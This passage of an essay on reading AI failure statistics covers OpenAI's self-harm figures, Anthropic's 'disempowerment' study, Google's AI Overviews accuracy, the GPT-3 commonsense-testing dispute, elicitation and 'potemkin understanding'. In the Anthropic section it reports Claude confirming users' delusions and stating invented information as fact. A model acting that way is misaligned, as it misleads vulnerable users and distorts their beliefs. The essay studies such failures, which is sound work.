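The table shows how many people may be in distress, not how many bad replies ChatGPT gave. Estimating the latter requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. For real use, it reported that unsatisfactory replies about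 self-harm and suicide had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. The drop could have been from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

### Per message, per conversation and per user

For the same events, the percentage depends on whether we count people, conversations or messages. Suppose 10,000 people each have ten conversations a week, with ten messages in each, for a total of 100,000 conversations and a million messages. Suppose also that every worrying conversation contains four worrying messages.

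| Who has worrying conversations | Share of users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, one conversation each | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| 15 people, all ten conversations | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 150 people, one conversation each | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.06% |

The first two cases have the same share of affected users, but the second has ten times as many worrying messages. The last two have the same share of worrying messages, but one affects ten times as many people. Converting a rate per message into a rate per user therefore requires knowing how the messages are spread among users.

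OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages and among 0.15% of users. If the flagged users sent as many messages as everyone else, about a third of their messages would show such signs. That seems high. They may write more than other users, and OpenAI's message count also includes implicit signs, while its user count includes only explicit ones.

The share of users affected can also depend on the length of time measured. If the same 0.15% of users were affected every week, the share affected over a year would still be 0.15%. If each user had an independent 0.15% chance every week, about 7.5% would be affected at least once in 52 weeks.

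*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest study of this kind, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the most common severe form, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. It told some users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

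At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Sharma and colleagues use this figure to illustrate a chatbot of that size, not as a count of Claude's conversations. It assumes that people use that chatbot for the same things as Claude. This matters because moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total.

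Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.5% of conversations about software and 8% of conversations about relationships. Its overall failure rate would be 1.25% with nine software conversations for every one about relationships, and 7.25% with the proportions reversed, although it would behave the same way within each topic. A company could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

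For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not calculate a rate per user. If everyone had ten conversations a week and severe cases occurred independently, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If all the severe cases came from a small group who had them in every conversation, only 0.076% of users would be affected. The true figure is probably in between, because people who hold a delusion are likely to return to it.

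The 0.076% also measures potential harm, as judged by another Claude model. On a test set, more than 95% of that model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" from one and a "severe" from the other count as agreement. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them. They consider this a likely minimum, since someone who is harmed may never go back and tell the chatbot.

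In a second dataset, made up of conversations on which users had given feedback, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, or different kinds of people may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results, users posted screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, replied that some of the screenshots were fake and that many of the real ones came from unusual searches. She added that Google had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries for which an Overview appeared.

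Her reply gave a rate and a denominator, which was the right kind of answer to anyone who had concluded from the screenshots that Overviews were usually dangerous. But most of the complaints were about false or ridiculous answers, and an answer can be false without violating a content policy. The denominator, "unique queries", was also unusual. If that means each wording counts once, a bad answer to a search that a million people made would count the same as one that a single person saw.

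Much later, the AI startup Oumi tested the Overviews' accuracy at the request of the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions. The Miami Herald reports that the Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. With that many questions, the margin of error from sampling is about one percentage point.

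An error rate of 9%, or one in 11, is about 630,000 times Google's rate of one in seven million. The two figures are compatible because the first is the share of test questions answered wrongly and the second is the rate of policy violations across real queries.

Google responded that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The choice of questions is a weakness, because SimpleQA's creators at OpenAI deliberately collected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and most people use Google for other things, such as finding a shop or a website. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared at first, so the test may include questions for which ordinary users would often see no Overview. GPT-5 judged the answers, although Oumi adjusted the results using a sample checked by hand.

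Several news outlets nevertheless applied the 9% to all of Google's traffic. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* started from more than five trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Nine per cent of five trillion is 450 billion a year, or about 51 million an hour, but only if every search produces an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives a maximum of 225 billion a year, which matches the same calculation if half of all searches produce one. Both figures also assume that Overviews are wrong as often in everyday searches as on SimpleQA, which the test can't establish.

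The Decoder reports that, between the two tests, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that answers both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% of all answers to 40%. Whether Overviews improved therefore depends on whether they are judged on accuracy alone or also on verifiability.

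Google's 2024 reply did not address the complaint about false answers, and Oumi's test addresses it only for one set of factual questions. To address it directly, someone would need a random sample of the Overviews people saw, with repeated searches counted each time. Independent reviewers would have to check each Overview in the sample, and Google would have to publish the share that were false, with the dangerous ones listed separately.

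## From "it failed" to "it cannot"

One failure rarely shows that an AI system cannot do a task, although people often draw that conclusion. The same system may succeed if the user rewords the prompt, adds or removes worked examples, changes the settings or tries again. Researchers call the choice of prompt, settings and number of tries elicitation.

Let E be the set of ways of asking that count, and r the success rate that somebody requires before calling the model able.

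it can: for at least one way of asking in E, the success rate is r or higher

it cannot: for every way of asking in E, the success rate is below r

"Can" is therefore an existence claim, that at least one way of asking works, and "cannot" is the universal claim that none does. A failure with one prompt refutes the claim that the model succeeds however people ask. It doesn't show whether the other prompts in E would fail, and it shows little even about the prompt that did. After one failure in one try, the 95% confidence interval for that prompt's success rate runs from 0 to 97.5%.

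People who write "it cannot" rarely state E or r. Both omissions caused trouble in a long dispute over GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020.

### The 157 tests

GPT-3 continued text that a user had begun, rather than replying as a chatbot would. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that these continuations were fluent but often showed a poor grasp of the world. In one example, somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, but the lawyer owns a clean and stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

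Davis and the cognitive scientist Marcus published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests that August. He used about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

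They also rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard for the language technology of the time, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so the remaining 80 could have come from an original set of 100 or 10,000.

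Other researchers have built whole test sets by keeping only the questions that some model gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on a test set built this way from its own mistakes. Similar models would also do badly, whatever their abilities. Because people disagree about many language questions, someone could even build a set on which a careful person scored zero.

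If AI Dungeon had always replied exactly as GPT-3 did, all 157 tests would have been failures. Some of the 71 successes must come from random variation between replies, and some from differences between the game and the model. AI Dungeon's developers had trained their version further on adventure stories. That month, users also reported that the game's first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, the previous model.

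Critics also objected to the grading. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold soup using a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, this didn't work and the diner had to share a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant asks to share a neighbour's spoon. But the prompt was already strange, and a strange story can reasonably continue in a strange way. The objection is weaker where the continuation makes no practical sense, as when GPT-3 had the owner of a wide table saw the door in half and remove the top half to get the table through the doorway.

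### New prompts and settings for the same model

Some early users had blamed prompts for GPT-3's failures before Marcus and Davis ran their tests. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from July, argued that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work, not that the model can't do the task. The same month, the writer Gwern, who had been experimenting with GPT-3 for weeks, wrote on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The tweet is quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, and has the same form as Dijkstra's remark about testing and bugs. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, another prompt or other settings eventually worked.

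There was good evidence for this. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 did slightly worse than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. With a better prompt, it got more than 70% right.

Settings can hide an ability too. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Gwern described how a model that is always wrong at temperature 0 might nearly always be right under a different procedure. Suppose the wrong answer begins with a word that has a 40% probability, and the right answer can begin with either of two words that have 30% each. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable word, so the model is always wrong. At temperature 1 it is right 60% of the time, and taking the most common answer from many replies would almost always give the right one.

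Settings made a large difference on Marcus and Davis's list, but in the opposite direction. The first 22 prompts are mostly household problems involving things like juice, soup and flour. GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of the 22 at temperature 0, not counting a mistyped duplicate. At Summers-Stay's preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7, it succeeded on only two of 21.

One of those two was the prompt about the table. The reply with the saw, which Marcus and Davis printed in their article, came from temperature 0. At the other settings, GPT-3 wrote that the owner would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Anyone who read only the article would not have seen that answer and could have concluded that GPT-3 was unable to work out how to move a table.

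### New models for the same prompts

Marcus was making a claim about more than one model. In January 2020 he had published a similar collection of GPT-2's failures and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That conclusion also covers later models built in the same way, so people can test it by giving a new model the old prompts. A success would count against the broad claim, but it wouldn't show that the old model could do the task.

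Gwern had already tried Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3, which handled them well. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran more retests for his post *My Bet* with an improved version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. Of six prompts from the 2020 article, the model got four clearly right. Alexander gave it half a mark for the lawyer prompt, because its answer now treated a bathing suit as inappropriate for court but suggested that the judge might be lenient.

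Alexander thought flawed questions caused some of the remaining errors. Both models had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus expected English. But Americans rarely tell one another, in English, that they speak fluent English, so someone from New Jersey who mentions being fluent in a language probably means a different one. When Alexander asked GPT-3 for the most likely first language of somebody who grew up in Trenton, it answered English.

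Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that Alexander's test was biased. He had retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. For example, when told that six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly gave the new total as seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022. Davis and Marcus reran 80 prompts and graded 40 replies as successes, 32 as failures and eight as flawed. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020, which they called only a slight improvement.

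Their objection to Alexander is correct, but their own comparison is flawed because the 45% averages two settings, while the 50% comes from one. On the first 22 prompts, which are the same in both years, the comparison comes out differently once the settings are separated.

| Model and temperature | Successes on the first 22 prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | 14 of 22 |
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 of 21 |
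| GPT-3 in 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 of 22 |

At the same temperature, the newer model did considerably better, although chance could explain part of the difference between two and eight. But the older model did better at temperature 0 than the newer one did at 0.7. These results don't support a firm ranking, because each prompt got only one reply and the same two people wrote the questions and graded the answers. They do show that the change from 45% to 50% is a poor measure of how much GPT-3 had improved.

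In 2023 another user put all 15 of Alexander's prompts to GPT-4, and it answered every one correctly. By then the prompts had been on the internet for up to three years, so the model might have seen them in training. But the user reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers, and many of the published copies included GPT-3's wrong continuations, which were unlikely to teach GPT-4 the right ones. As Alexander had expected, these failures did not mark a limit of the approach. He stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about whether such models have real intelligence.

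Researchers can make the same mistake as the readers of a screenshot when they cite an old system's failures as limits of current ones. Bowman describes a well-known case from 2017, when Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test and to 50 on another. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the same versions, roughly halving the error rate. Yet later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general.

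Part of the cause is delay. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the 2021 meeting of a leading conference, all analysing language models of this kind. None studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model that researchers could have tested with nearly the same software scored 96%. Anyone reading the recent literature would therefore have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

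Bowman calls this underclaiming and thinks it can do harm. A company that sees a model working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't work. It may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the model is biased.

### Nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an article in The Economist with absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, such as what the world record is for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 answered such questions as if they made sense, and Hofstadter saw in this a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's "flashy surface".

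The LessWrong user rictic answered with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Rictic's prompt instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events. Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or nonsensical, and published the first and only attempt in full. According to rictic, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart. This is good evidence against the claim that no prompt could get GPT-3 to recognise nonsense.

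Other users who tried the prompt had mixed results. In one attempt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and how large a house the writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. Both questions are sensible but have obscure answers. In another, it gave the same reply to a multiplication with many decimal places. A third user generated 20 replies to each question and kept the one the model rated most probable. This worked much better, although GPT-3 said "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit into a Tesla, where "no" would have been the natural answer.

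One commenter argued that rictic's prompt had made the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that continues text should initially assign a very low probability to a question being nonsense. Suppose that probability is one in 10,000, and the model objects only once it reaches 80%. The odds then have to rise from about 1 to 10,000 to 4 to 1, a factor of 40,000. If the user says that some of the questions will be nonsense, the initial probability might be one in three, and a factor of eight is enough. Crude clues, such as two words that rarely occur together, could supply a factor of eight but hardly one of 40,000. A person who understood the question could tell that it was nonsense without being warned.

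This is a fair objection to treating the two tests as equivalent. GPT-3 could identify nonsense when warned about it, but Hofstadter's examples suggest that it often failed to do so without a warning. Identifying nonsense with a warning and identifying it without one are separate abilities, so evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To check, he added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", put some worked examples into the prompt, and published every question he asked with that prompt. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones, including whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it answered, it was right five times and wrong twice. It correctly said that a solar eclipse would be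 visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but wrongly said the same of 7 April.

Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to be doing better than chance but was certainly not reliable, and he noted that the sample was small. For five right answers out of seven, the exact 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%. His result is more informative than Hofstadter's examples or rictic's transcript because he designed the questions to distinguish two explanations and reported all of them, but it still covers only one family of prompts. Later that year, users reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special instruction.

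### Successes that prove too little

Gwern's maxim is right about failures, but it overstates what a success proves. A right answer proves only that the model produced it, and people usually want to infer more than that.

A correct answer may be luck. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a model that knows the answer is at most twice as likely to get one right. If the answer is a whole number from one to ten, like the number of frogs on the log, the model that knows it is at most about ten times as likely to be right. Guessing a six-digit product almost never works, so one correct product is strong evidence that the model either calculated the number or had seen it before.

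The second possibility matters because a model can find or remember an answer it could not have worked out. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them.

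This literature search was useful and the answers were genuine, but it was evidence that GPT-5 could find proofs, not that it could invent them. Bloom's correction also did not show that GPT-5 was unable to prove anything new, since a model that looks up one answer may be able to work out another. To separate the two abilities, a tester needs problems that nobody has solved, or new variants of old problems, such as those Alexander wrote.

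The person writing the prompts can also supply part of the success. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* lists several ways casual users fooled themselves. They could undo a reply and try again until they got a good one, or cut off the text before it went wrong. They shared interesting transcripts rather than dull failures, and readers passed on the most interesting ones. Someone who rejects 19 wrong answers and keeps the twentieth has supplied the knowledge of which answer was right.

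Retrying is legitimate when the user can recognize a correct answer without knowing it beforehand. If a model writes a correct program only 5% of the time but the user has software that reliably tests programs, 60 tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct program. The model and the testing software together can do the task, even though the model alone usually fails. A lawyer who asks for a relevant case has no such software and would have to check all 60 answers by hand.

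### How reliable an ability has to be

Even a success that involves no memorised text and no selection may not show an ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described an unskilled darts player who hits the bull once. It was obviously possible for this player to hit the bull, but most people would not say the player is able to. If the chance is 1% per throw, the player has a 95% chance of hitting the bull at least once in 300 throws, but still a 99% chance of missing on the next throw.

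"Can" is therefore ambiguous between possibility and ability. In the formula at the start of the section, r is just above zero on the possibility reading and higher on the ability reading, by an amount that depends on the task and on what the success is for. A good basketball player misses most three-point shots but is clearly able to make them, while a pharmacist who got half of all doses right would not count as able to work out doses. A very low r may be right for someone seeking instructions for a weapon, who can retry and can recognise a correct reply.

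The research organisation METR shows how much the choice matters. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks a model completes. From these results it fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success according to how long a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates, published in December 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, although both describe the same model on the same tasks.

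The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve held for very short tasks, a 95% bar would reduce the horizon to just under two minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR's estimate at 50% had a wide margin of error and has since changed. But it means that "Claude can do tasks that take a person almost five hours" and "Claude can't be trusted with a task of half an hour" could both be reasonable descriptions of that model.

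An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks each time, just as an attack's success rate per try doesn't show how many goals the attack can achieve. If a model always completes the same 80% of its tasks, users can learn which tasks to avoid. If it instead has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it will complete only about 33% of them five times in a row (0.8^5), so a successful trial run doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed.

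Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured accuracy and consistency separately for 14 models. Accuracy improved considerably from one generation to the next, but consistency barely improved. A company that sees a new model complete a task for the first time should therefore repeat the task before relying on the model, even if its average score is much higher than its predecessor's.

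### What could support a "cannot"

An argument from how a model works can show that no prompt will work, which no list of failures can do. A participant in the LessWrong discussion offered one for GPT-3. The model performs a fixed number of calculations for each token and can't repeat a step as often as a problem requires, so it should be unable to solve problems that need many nested steps.

The argument is sound only when the model has to answer immediately. If GPT-3 writes out its working, it does another round of calculations for each new token and can use the earlier steps in the text. Early users found that it failed some simple mathematical problems when it had to answer at once, but solved them when the prompt set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. The argument therefore supports only "it cannot do this in one step", and E has to exclude prompts that let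 the model show its working.

Without an argument of this kind, support for "cannot" has to come from searching for a prompt that works. The tester should try different wordings and temperatures, include worked examples, repeat attempts, and publish every attempt, including any that succeeded. Even a hundred failed prompts don't put an upper limit on the success rate of the best possible prompt, because nobody can randomly sample all the prompts a user might invent.

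An enthusiast tends to search until a prompt works, while a critic tends to stop at the first failure, so a claim that a model cannot do something is more convincing from someone who wanted to find a prompt that worked. The claim is also more useful if it states its limits, such as "With 50 prompts and 20 tries each, no prompt got this version to give the right answer more than twice."

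## From a list of errors to a lack of understanding

People who collect an AI system's errors often want to show that it does not understand what it writes about. This claim goes further than "it cannot do the task", because it concerns how the system arrives at its answers, including the right ones. A child who has memorised the times tables may give the right product without understanding multiplication, and a mathematician who does understand it may still make a mistake. A list of errors therefore supports the claim that a system lacks understanding only if we also assume that understanding would prevent errors of that kind.

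### The error collection of January 2023

In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus and Davis opened a public collection of errors by language models, with help from several other researchers. It included only failures, with no matching record of successes. Anyone could read it or add to it. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error briefly, supply a screenshot or the text, and give an email address for verification, which the site did not publish. They could also add the type of error, a link and further comments. They did not have to say how many times they had tried.

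Marcus and Davis left out successes because another site, ShareGPT, already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds, and because they wanted to balance press coverage that dwelt on what ChatGPT did well. They conceded that one could argue for including successes. Readers could not work out ChatGPT's failure rate from ShareGPT either, because its users also chose which conversations to share.

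The founders wrote that "no single example can suffice", because a model's answer can depend on irrelevant similarities to its training text. They cited Razeghi and colleagues, who found that language models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in that text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. Outsiders could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, so Marcus and Davis thought the best anyone could do was to document general tendencies. But a tendency like this one is a difference between two rates. An error collection would receive wrong answers involving both kinds of number, and finding the difference would require counting the correct answers too.

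The collection could show the variety of errors that language models make. Entries from the first week include miscounted letters, a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and four invented female US presidents. Marcus and Davis had been testing language models for three years, with a particular focus on simple arithmetic, but it was other people who thought to check whether the models could count. Each genuine entry proves an existence claim, and each new kind of error gives researchers something to test properly.

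The number of entries means much less. At least four people reported in the first week that ChatGPT had miscounted the letters in a word, but nobody knows how many had tried. Nearly all the early entries concern ChatGPT, the model everybody was trying at the time, so they do not show that it made more errors than its rivals. If contributions had stopped a year later, it could have been because the models had improved or because the contributors had lost interest.

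Marcus and Davis nevertheless hoped the collection would help readers judge how far ChatGPT's output reflected "a clear understanding of the world". One can get from errors to that kind of judgement by a strict, diagnostic or statistical argument, and each needs different evidence.

### The strict argument and human mistakes

The strict argument has two premises:

1. Whatever understands a subject never makes this error.
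2. The model made this error.

The argument is that no one who understands the subject makes this error, the model made it, and so the model does not understand the subject. This is valid, and one genuine example establishes the second premise. But the first premise is a universal claim, so one person who understands the subject and still makes the error would refute it.

People often give wrong answers about things they understand. In the Moses illusion, psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. In an early entry in the error collection, a chocolate bar and a candy cost €1.10 together, and the bar costs €1 more than the candy. The model said that the candy cost 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. University students who understand subtraction often make the same mistake with a well-known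 version of this puzzle about a bat and a ball.

In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 28.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options also chose walking, though presumably almost all of them knew that washing a car requires the car. Careless clicking may explain some of these answers, but it would explain all of them only if 57% of the participants had answered at random.

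*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) draws about as strong a conclusion from failures as anyone has. It calls GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance". The strict argument can't support this, since people who can reason also get reasoning problems wrong, and Arkoudas describes human reasoning as "fluid and messy". If GPT-4 were utterly incapable of reasoning, the flashes would also need some other explanation, such as luck or memorised text. Both the failures and the flashes would fit the weaker claim that GPT-4 reasoned unreliably in 2023.

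In 2022, Alexander used human mistakes to argue against Marcus. He put the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for the model, and he asked whether the child had a model of the world. One child is a tiny sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on the premise that someone who understands the world never makes such mistakes. Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that people's weaknesses are a poor standard for AI, because nobody should get credit for building a machine that makes arithmetic errors. This is a fair point about what engineers should aim for, but it doesn't defend the strict argument, which is about which mistakes understanding rules out.

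### What a kind of error can reveal

The diagnostic argument replaces "never" with a claim about causes:

1. Errors of this kind usually come from a particular method, such as continuing a text in the most familiar way.
2. The model made an error of this kind.
3. Using that method is not understanding.

The conclusion is that the model probably did not understand the question. Teachers often reason this way. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has evidently added the numerators and the denominators, and a single such answer is good evidence of this because hardly any other method produces it. The inference is harder to justify for language models because researchers know much less about what else could have produced the error.

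Follow-up questions can help show whether an error reflects a lack of understanding. One contributor to the error collection asked ChatGPT whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on a Friday the 13th. ChatGPT replied that this was only a superstition, an error that resembles the Moses illusion. But when the contributor asked directly whether the claim about the date was true, ChatGPT said yes and gave the date of New Year's Day as 13 January. The second reply is better evidence of a real gap than the first, because somebody who falls for the Moses question would normally notice the mistake when asked whose ark it was. However, ChatGPT may have been sticking to what it had already written. Asking the same direct question in a new conversation would have tested this.

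In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often a diagnosis of this sort applies. They began with why exams work for people. An exam can test understanding of a concept with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

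In their notation, f(x) is 1 if somebody considers x a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. A model may have an interpretation that no person would have. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still get others wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian story. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, failed to complete a poem in one, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

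The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 55% | 47% and 66% |
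| Write an example under given constraints | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The 55% means that the models misjudged about 27.5% of the examples. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%. Misjudging 27.5% is bad, but much better than being wrong more than half the time, which is how the 55% is easily misread.

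The results refute the universal claim that a model that can define a concept can also use it. Exceptions were also common in the models tested, which were already fairly old by 2026. The inference from these errors to a lack of understanding is weaker, because it assumes that people don't fail in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that a person who passes a keystone can use the concept. But whether a definition is a keystone for people is an empirical question, and plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but fail to recognise an example. It would be fairer to give students the same tasks and compare their potemkin rate with the models' rate. Some errors may also have causes largely unrelated to the concept. A model receives text as tokens, not as sounds, so it could misjudge a rhyme even if it knows what a rhyme scheme is.

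The psychologist Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that outlying failures should outweigh average success when researchers judge whether a model can reason about other minds. In a standard test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who cannot see inside reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that this person would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and the model still predicted chocolate. A model that had memorised how such stories usually go could pass the standard version a thousand times and still fail when the bag is transparent.

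This is a good argument for altering the questions, but it does not justify giving failures more weight than successes in general. Suppose a model that understands the stories gets 95% right, whether familiar or altered, while a model that has memorised them gets 95% of the familiar ones right and 10% of the altered ones. A familiar story can't distinguish the two models, whatever the answer. With an altered story, either result is informative, since a failure favours memorisation by 18 to one (0.90/0.05) and a success favours understanding by 9.5 to one (0.95/0.10).

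The 18-to-one ratio also depends on how often something that understands would slip. If it slipped on such a trick question 28.5% of the time, as people did on the car wash question, the ratio would drop to about three to one. Someone who tries 20 alterations has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure even in a model that gets each one right 95% of the time, so they need to report the successes too.

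### Patterns across many items

The statistical argument does not depend on any single error. It compares how often a model fails on different items with what each explanation predicts:

1. If the model applied the relevant rule, it would do about equally well on items A and B.
2. If it relied on familiar patterns of text, it would do worse on B.
3. It does much worse on B.

The conclusion is that familiar patterns explain the model's performance better than understanding does. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues tested this with rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet. Deciphering a message this way takes no judgement about what it is likely to say. Yet GPT-4 deciphered 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its wrong answers tended to be more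 plausible than the correct ones. In one message it turned "escalation of functions" into "escalation of conflicts" and "his focus" into "his proofs".

In an even more striking example from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Whether a tester reported that GPT-4 could count or added another error to the collection would have depended on which length they happened to test.

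These figures are out of date, but the pattern persisted after GPT-4. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the experiments with OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On shift ciphers, which include rot-13, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens on the unlikely ones, which suggests they were harder for it.

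There is strong evidence that familiarity affected the answers, but it doesn't show that the models relied on familiarity alone. A system that only guessed plausible sentences would almost never get an unlikely one right, so GPT-4 must have made some use of the cipher to get 13% of them right. People also guess ahead when they decipher a message by hand, and they can check each guess letter by letter. A fair test would measure how much people's accuracy depends on the likelihood of the answer.

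### Repeated and paired tests of the car wash question

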